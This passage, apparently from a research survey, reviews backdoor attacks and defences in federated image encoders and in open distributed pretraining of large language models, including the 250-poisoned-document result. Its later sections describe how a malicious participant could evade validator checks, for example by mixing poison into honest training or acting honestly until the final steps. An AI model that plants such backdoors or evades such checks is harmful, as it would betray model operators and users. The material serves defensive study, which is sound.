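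SABRE-FL also needs embeddings of the clients' own images. This creates a new privacy risk, because whoever runs the detector could use the embeddings for attribute inference.

The amount of privacy a federation loses by letting the server inspect individual updates depends on its data. Updates from text can reveal whole sentences, so a keyboard company's users would lose a lot of privacy. Contrastive updates on images are probably harder to invert, and a few hospitals with contracts between them may accept a server that sees their models, despite the risk of membership inference.

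### Scanning the finished encoder

A check on the averaged encoder avoids the conflict, because secure aggregation reveals the average anyway. It can't identify the attacker, but it can warn people before they use the encoder.

Scanning a downstream classifier can miss a backdoor in its encoder. Neural Cleanse, a scanner for classifiers, looks for a class that an unusually small trigger can make the classifier predict. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) tested it on an encoder whose backdoor targeted the digit one in SVHN. A classifier for SVHN scored 2.18, above the scanner's threshold of 2. Classifiers for STL10 and traffic signs, built on the same encoder, scored 1.23 and 1.49 and so passed, because those datasets don't contain the target class.

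Feng and colleagues' own method, DECREE, scans the encoder directly and needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a backdoor makes the embeddings of images containing the trigger very similar. Adding a trigger to 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images raised the average similarity of their embeddings from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean encoder and from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored one.

DECREE therefore searches for the smallest trigger that makes all images embed alike. The trigger has a pattern *t* and a mask *m*, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. If $x'$ is an image *x* with the trigger added and β is the required similarity, the search solves

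$$\min_{m,\,t}\ \|m\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p,q} \cos\big(f(x'_p), f(x'_q)\big) > \beta$$

for a batch of *N* images. (The paper's formula defines the mask the other way round, which would make the search look for the largest trigger.) In a clean encoder, only a large trigger can make a dog and a ship embed alike. In a backdoored one, a small patch is enough. The usual cutoff is about a tenth of the image, or roughly 102 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture. Feng and colleagues tested 444 encoders and report consistently high accuracy, even without the original training data.

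They assumed a fixed trigger that works on every image, such as a patch, but some newer attacks don't use one. IPBA edits the whole picture almost invisibly, and Wang and colleagues found that the triggers DECREE recovered from its encoders were all above the cutoff. DECREE also failed to detect HPE, although HPE uses a patch as small as 3×3 pixels. HPE's artificial positives may spread the triggered images over a wider area of the embedding space, so that no small patch brings their embeddings close enough together.

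### Repairing the finished encoder

Training an encoder is expensive, so its owner may prefer removing a backdoor to retraining from scratch. One way to remove it is distillation, which Saha and colleagues used. A student encoder learns to imitate a teacher encoder on clean images. *On the Effectiveness of Distillation in Mitigating Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoder* (2024) used distillation to reduce attack success from 80.9% to 27.5%, with a 6.35% loss in accuracy. *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (2024) first locates the layers that hold useful knowledge and then distils from them, using less than 5% of the clean data.

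Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SSLDefender*, combined distillation with a search for the trigger. A small generator network first learns a pattern that makes different images embed alike, much as in DECREE. The backdoored encoder then serves as the student, and a copy fine-tuned on clean images serves as the teacher. If *D* is a distance between two sets of embeddings, and $f_S$ and $f_T$ are the student and the teacher, the student minimises

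$$L = \alpha\, D\big(f_S(x'), f_S(x)\big) + \beta\, D\big(f_S(x), f_T(x)\big)$$

The first term trains the student to ignore the recovered trigger, and the second preserves its ordinary knowledge. Both are necessary. In a test against BadEncoder with a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10, the first term alone cut attack success from 98.9% to 0.9% but lowered clean accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%. The second term alone left attack success at 65.3%. Together, they cut attack success to 0.6% and kept clean accuracy at 81.2%.

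The method did about as well with BYOL on CIFAR-10, reducing the attack's success rate from 99.0% to 1.9%. On Tiny-ImageNet, it reduced the rate from 98.6% to 1.0%, but accuracy fell by six percentage points. It also removed backdoors with two less visible kinds of trigger, which are harder to find than patches in a trigger search. The repair took about a ninth as long as retraining for the same number of epochs.

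Zhang and colleagues also repaired an encoder using a trigger recovered by DECREE, which left attack success at 35.2%, compared with 1.9% for their own trigger. The same table lists a gain of 6.5 percentage points in accuracy for SSLDefender, but this seems to be a mistake. The figures before the repair match those for a SimCLR encoder elsewhere in the paper, while the figures after it match those for BYOL. The SimCLR encoder's accuracy rose by only 0.4 points.

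SSLDefender needs clean images, and in most tests these came from the test set, which closely resembles the training data. Clean images from other datasets still reduced BadEncoder's success rate on CIFAR-10 to between 6% and 8%, but accuracy fell from 83.2% to between 73% and 81%. A server that holds no client data would have to accept a similar loss or ask the clients to run the repair. The repair should also wait until training ends, because malicious clients could plant the backdoor again in the next round.

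The attacks in these tests all targeted encoders trained in one place. HPE hides its backdoor in weights that ordinary training rarely changes, so fine-tuning the teacher on clean images might leave much of the backdoor intact. If a repair fails, the encoder's owner can still screen inputs while the encoder is in use. *DeDe* trains a decoder on the suspect encoder to detect inputs that activate a backdoor. If a picture of a cat has the embedding of an airplane, an image decoded from that embedding shouldn't look much like the cat.

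## Language-model pretraining open to outside participants

The encoders in these experiments were small, and researchers simulated the federations that trained them. Strangers already pretrain large language models together over the internet. The largest of these models has 72 billion parameters, and anyone with enough hardware could help train it. These runs use public text, so the main risk is that a participant damages the model or plants a backdoor in it.

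### Exchanging updates every twenty minutes

GPUs training a model in a data centre exchange data at every step. Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for that, so outside participants train for many steps on their own between exchanges, as in federated averaging.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how this worked for the 72-billion-parameter model. In each round, participant *r* starts from the shared weights $\theta_t$, takes 30 training steps on its share of the text and ends with weights $\theta_r$. It then uploads the difference, $\Delta_r = \theta_t - \theta_r$, known as a pseudo-gradient. Every participant downloads the *R* differences selected for that round and computes the same new model:

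$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\alpha}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \Delta_r$$

For most of the run, α was 1, so without compression the new model would have been the plain average of the participants' models, which is federated averaging with equal weights.

Compression makes the uploads about 146 times smaller. A participant sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. That takes 896 bits instead of 131,072. The participant adds most of what it left out to its next update. A round took 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication.

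Another approach splits the model across computers. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) divided an 8.6-billion-parameter model, Pluralis-8B, into seven consecutive groups of layers, called stages. Each outside computer held one of the five middle stages, while the operator, Pluralis Research, ran the first and last. Separate programs passed each piece of text through one computer per stage and sent the error signals back along the same route. Every 20 steps, computers holding the same stage averaged 5% of their weights, so each weight was averaged about once every 400 steps.

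### The largest runs

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Templar-1B, also in the table, as the first language-model pretraining run that anyone could join. The figures for INTELLECT-1 and Consilience come from the comparison in Lidin and colleagues (2026).

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Participants | Who could join |
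|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 nodes at once | Approved participants |
| Consilience (Psyche) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Not given | Approved participants |
| Templar-1B | 1.2 billion | 100–200 billion (estimated) | 15 updates averaged per round | Anyone |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70 in total, up to 20 per round | Anyone with the hardware |
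| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 nodes in total, about 60 at once | Anyone with the hardware, for middle stages only |

In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues called Covenant-72B the largest run of its kind in both model size and computation. Pluralis-8B, which finished in June, was much smaller but used more computers. Covenant-72B performs about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's model, but did worse on some tests of common sense. Open runs can therefore produce usable models, though these are far from the best current ones.

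Covenant-72B's operators expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, data-centre GPUs that few individuals own. Participants could join Pluralis-8B with one 24 GB consumer GPU, 80 GB of RAM and a fast internet connection.

These counts don't show how many independent parties took part. Lidin and colleagues counted registrations on a blockchain and call 70 a lower bound, because a registration can change hands. But one owner can hold several registrations, so the true number could be lower. An attacker with four of the 20 places in a round would supply a fifth of the average. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, that share of malicious clients was enough to plant a reliable backdoor in an image encoder.

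### Public text and public updates

Templar-1B and Pluralis-8B were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, and Covenant-72B was trained mostly on another public collection of web text. Participants therefore had no private training data to protect from membership inference or reconstruction. In the Templar and Covenant runs, they put their individual updates in cloud storage where every other participant could read them.

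Pluralis tries to keep the model's weights secret, so that contributors can't copy the finished model and its value stays with the network that trained it. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights. That may be true of outside contributors, but the operator had its own computers in all seven stages.

Privacy would matter if hospitals or companies pretrained a model on their own confidential documents. But secure aggregation would rule out the checks used in the Templar and Covenant runs, just as it rules out EmInspector. Those checks also require the validator to know which text each participant should have trained on.

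### Checks on participants' updates

A dishonest participant in the Covenant run controls its own training, as any malicious client does. But it can't give its update more weight by enlarging it, because the software rescales each update relative to the median update length. This blocks the enlarged updates that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used to attack next-word prediction.

Participants earn tokens for useful updates, so some may cheat for money without wanting to harm the model. The scoring system, Gauntlet, addresses both problems. Its main test measures how much an update improves the model. If *L* is the average loss on a random sample *D* of the training text, and β is a small step size, participant *r*'s score is

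$$\text{score}_r = L(\theta_t, D) - L(\theta_t - \beta \Delta_r, D)$$

If the loss is 2.500 before the update and 2.498 after it, the score is 0.002. An update that makes the model worse gets a negative score. Scores vary a lot from round to round, so the validator ranks the participants it tests and updates a long-term rating for each, much as in competitive games. In the Templar run, the validator could test only five participants per round.

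Gauntlet has two other main checks:

- To catch participants that copy someone else's update, the validator gives each one its own text to train on. It then compares the improvement on that text with the improvement on other text. A copied update should help about equally with both.
- Participants also send a few of their current weights, which show whether their model has fallen behind the shared one. Each failure cuts part of the participant's score by a quarter, so four in a row leave less than a third of it.

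Lidin and colleagues found in simulations that the rating rose for a participant that trained on twice as much text as usual and dropped for one that had fallen three rounds behind. They didn't test a participant that was planting a backdoor, and they acknowledge that Gauntlet may fail to detect some malicious behaviour. Participants also have to trust the validator. In the 2025 version, the validator with the most money at stake chose whose updates to include, so a dishonest one could have favoured its accomplices.

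Pluralis relies more on controlling who can join and what they can access. A contributor running a middle stage receives compressed results from the previous stage instead of the text. That contributor can still corrupt the results it passes on, the error signals it sends back or the weights it submits for averaging. The operator checks that each new computer runs unmodified software, and only the operator's own computers calculate the averages.

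Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confirm what a computer does after admitting it, and they don't explain how the software check would stop an owner from altering the program later. The number of examples each computer reports having processed determines its weight in the average. About 12 outside computers and four of the operator's shared each middle stage, so outsiders may have supplied most of the average there.

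### Why a check on average loss can miss a backdoor

The validator's random sample of ordinary text will almost never contain a backdoor's trigger. Suppose the trigger appears in one of every million passages, and a malicious update raises the loss on those passages by 10. The average loss over all passages then rises by only 0.00001, which is 1/200 of the 0.002 improvement in the example above. A small sample would probably contain no passage with the trigger, so the measured effect would be zero.

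The attacker can earn a good score by training honestly on its assigned text and adding a few poisoned examples. The poisoned examples may make its update slightly less useful than an honest one, but Gauntlet gives higher ratings to participants that process more text, so an attacker with spare GPUs could make up the difference and even outrank honest participants. The check on assigned text wouldn't catch the attacker, because it did train on that text.

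Gauntlet lets participants use extra text and change their training settings because this can produce better updates. The validator therefore can't reliably identify dishonest updates by repeating the training on the text it assigned, since honest updates may also differ from its result. Comparing participants with each other isn't reliable either; Qian and colleagues found that backdoored image encoders can look more typical than honest ones.

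### The 250-document result

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much poisoned text it takes to backdoor a language model during pretraining. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using ordinary centralised training. Larger models got more text, normally about 20 tokens per parameter. Each model's text had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered randomly through it. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller models and ran every setup three times, giving 72 models in total.

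Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher for less predictable text, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

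With 250 documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which would be about 155,000 documents of this length. Carlini and Terzis had found something similar for captioned images.

Souly and colleagues also continued training Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, with poisoned examples that made it switch from English to German. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The attack needed more of them when each batch contained many, perhaps because poisoned examples have to appear in enough separate training steps. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

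Producing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours. Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complex ones, such as harmful actions by an AI agent, would need more poisoned data. They also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they made models comply with harmful requests when a prompt contained a trigger, but they planted that backdoor during fine-tuning.

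### Poison that arrives through one participant

An attacker could post poisoned documents on the web and wait for them to enter the public training text. Honest participants would then train on them, and Souly and colleagues' result would probably carry over fairly well, because averaging doesn't dilute a document more than a large batch does. In the Covenant run, a document is one of 192 examples in a participant's batch, and up to 20 participants' updates are averaged. With 20 participants, its weight is 1/192 × 1/20, or 1/3,840, the same as in a single central batch of 3,840 examples. This calculation ignores compression and the way participants' models drift apart during their 30 steps, so the number of documents needed could differ.

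A malicious participant could easily supply 250 poisoned documents. It trains on 5,760 examples per round, so 250 would be only about 4% of its training examples for one round. It could use as many in every round it joined, or design a harmful update directly.

However, the result doesn't show that 250 documents in one participant's data would be enough to plant a backdoor. Souly and colleagues spread the poisoned documents throughout training. A participant that used them all in one round would fit them into 30 steps from the same starting point, which may be less effective, and the other participants' training could then weaken the backdoor. The attacker would do better to return regularly or join near the end. For Covenant-72B, the backdoor would also have to survive the operators' fine-tuning on 14.8 billion tokens, which took place outside the open run.

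Souly and colleagues' findings undermine the argument that a small participant is harmless because the others contribute so much clean text. Their largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as their smallest, yet the attack still succeeded with the same 250 poisoned documents.

### Experiments on distributed training

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which one participant plants a backdoor during the averaged pretraining of a large language model. The closest evidence is *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), in which 16 computers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and shared small sets of added weights with their neighbours. One attacker trained its model to refuse requests containing the word "BadMagic". By the last round, the most affected honest computer refused up to 78% of such requests, compared with 5% when nobody attacked.

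That attacker was one of 16 participants, a share close to that of a single participant in a full Covenant round, which has 20. The backdoor was also hard to notice early on, because the refusal rate stayed close to normal for the first twelve rounds before rising sharply. But the numbers may not carry over to pretraining, because fine-tuning starts from a finished model and the computers exchanged weights with neighbours instead of computing one global average.

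A participant who holds only a middle stage of the model may also be able to plant a backdoor. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026), the attacker separately trains a backdoored substitute model, then gradually introduces the backdoor through its stage while the group fine-tunes the real model. The attack would probably be harder in the Pluralis run, where contributors couldn't download the first and last stages to build an accurate substitute.

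Most tests of defences for distributed training measure whether the model still learns, and many use tiny or poor models. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) trained a model with 0.4 million parameters to predict characters in Shakespeare, with three malicious participants out of 20. Perplexity fell from over 60 to about 10–12. *FedLNS* (2026) screened updates in federations where 40% of clients were malicious. For a GPT model trained on Wikipedia text, it reduced perplexity to 1,282, compared with 1,450 for the best competing defence. That is still extremely high, roughly equivalent to choosing among 1,282 equally likely tokens, so the result is little evidence of whether the defence would protect a useful model.

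*SENTINEL* (2026) covers models split into stages, like Pluralis-8B. It keeps running averages of the signals that pass between stages and flags computers whose signals deviate too much. Its proof shows that malicious computers that escape detection have little effect on whether training converges. A backdoor can succeed without affecting convergence, so the proof doesn't rule one out.

Random audits could catch backdoors that these checks miss. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, tested this with 100 simulated trainers, half of them malicious. One trainer at a time updated a small image classifier, with no averaging. When the model's owner relied only on honest trainers' updates to remove the backdoor, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time. When the owner also audited a random 10% of steps and made trainers caught cheating less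 likely to be chosen again, the success rate fell to 7.2%. The audits added about 3% to the computing time.

Honest training alone failed because planting the backdoor was much faster than removing it. In Seddik and colleagues' model of the process, two malicious steps were enough to plant it, and removing it took 28 honest steps in a row. The chance that the next 28 steps are all honest is about one in 268 million if half the trainers are malicious, and about one in 19 if a tenth are.

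The audits work only if the owner can check a step reliably, and the experiment assumed that an audit detects 90% of malicious updates. Gauntlet lets participants vary the training, which would make such a check difficult. *SENTINEL* warns that random checks can be too slow, because some attacks ruin training within a few steps. Seddik and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know when training will end. Attackers who knew could behave honestly until the last few steps and then plant a backdoor, leaving no time to remove it. Open runs often show their progress publicly, so an operator would be safer doing the last part of training on its own computers.
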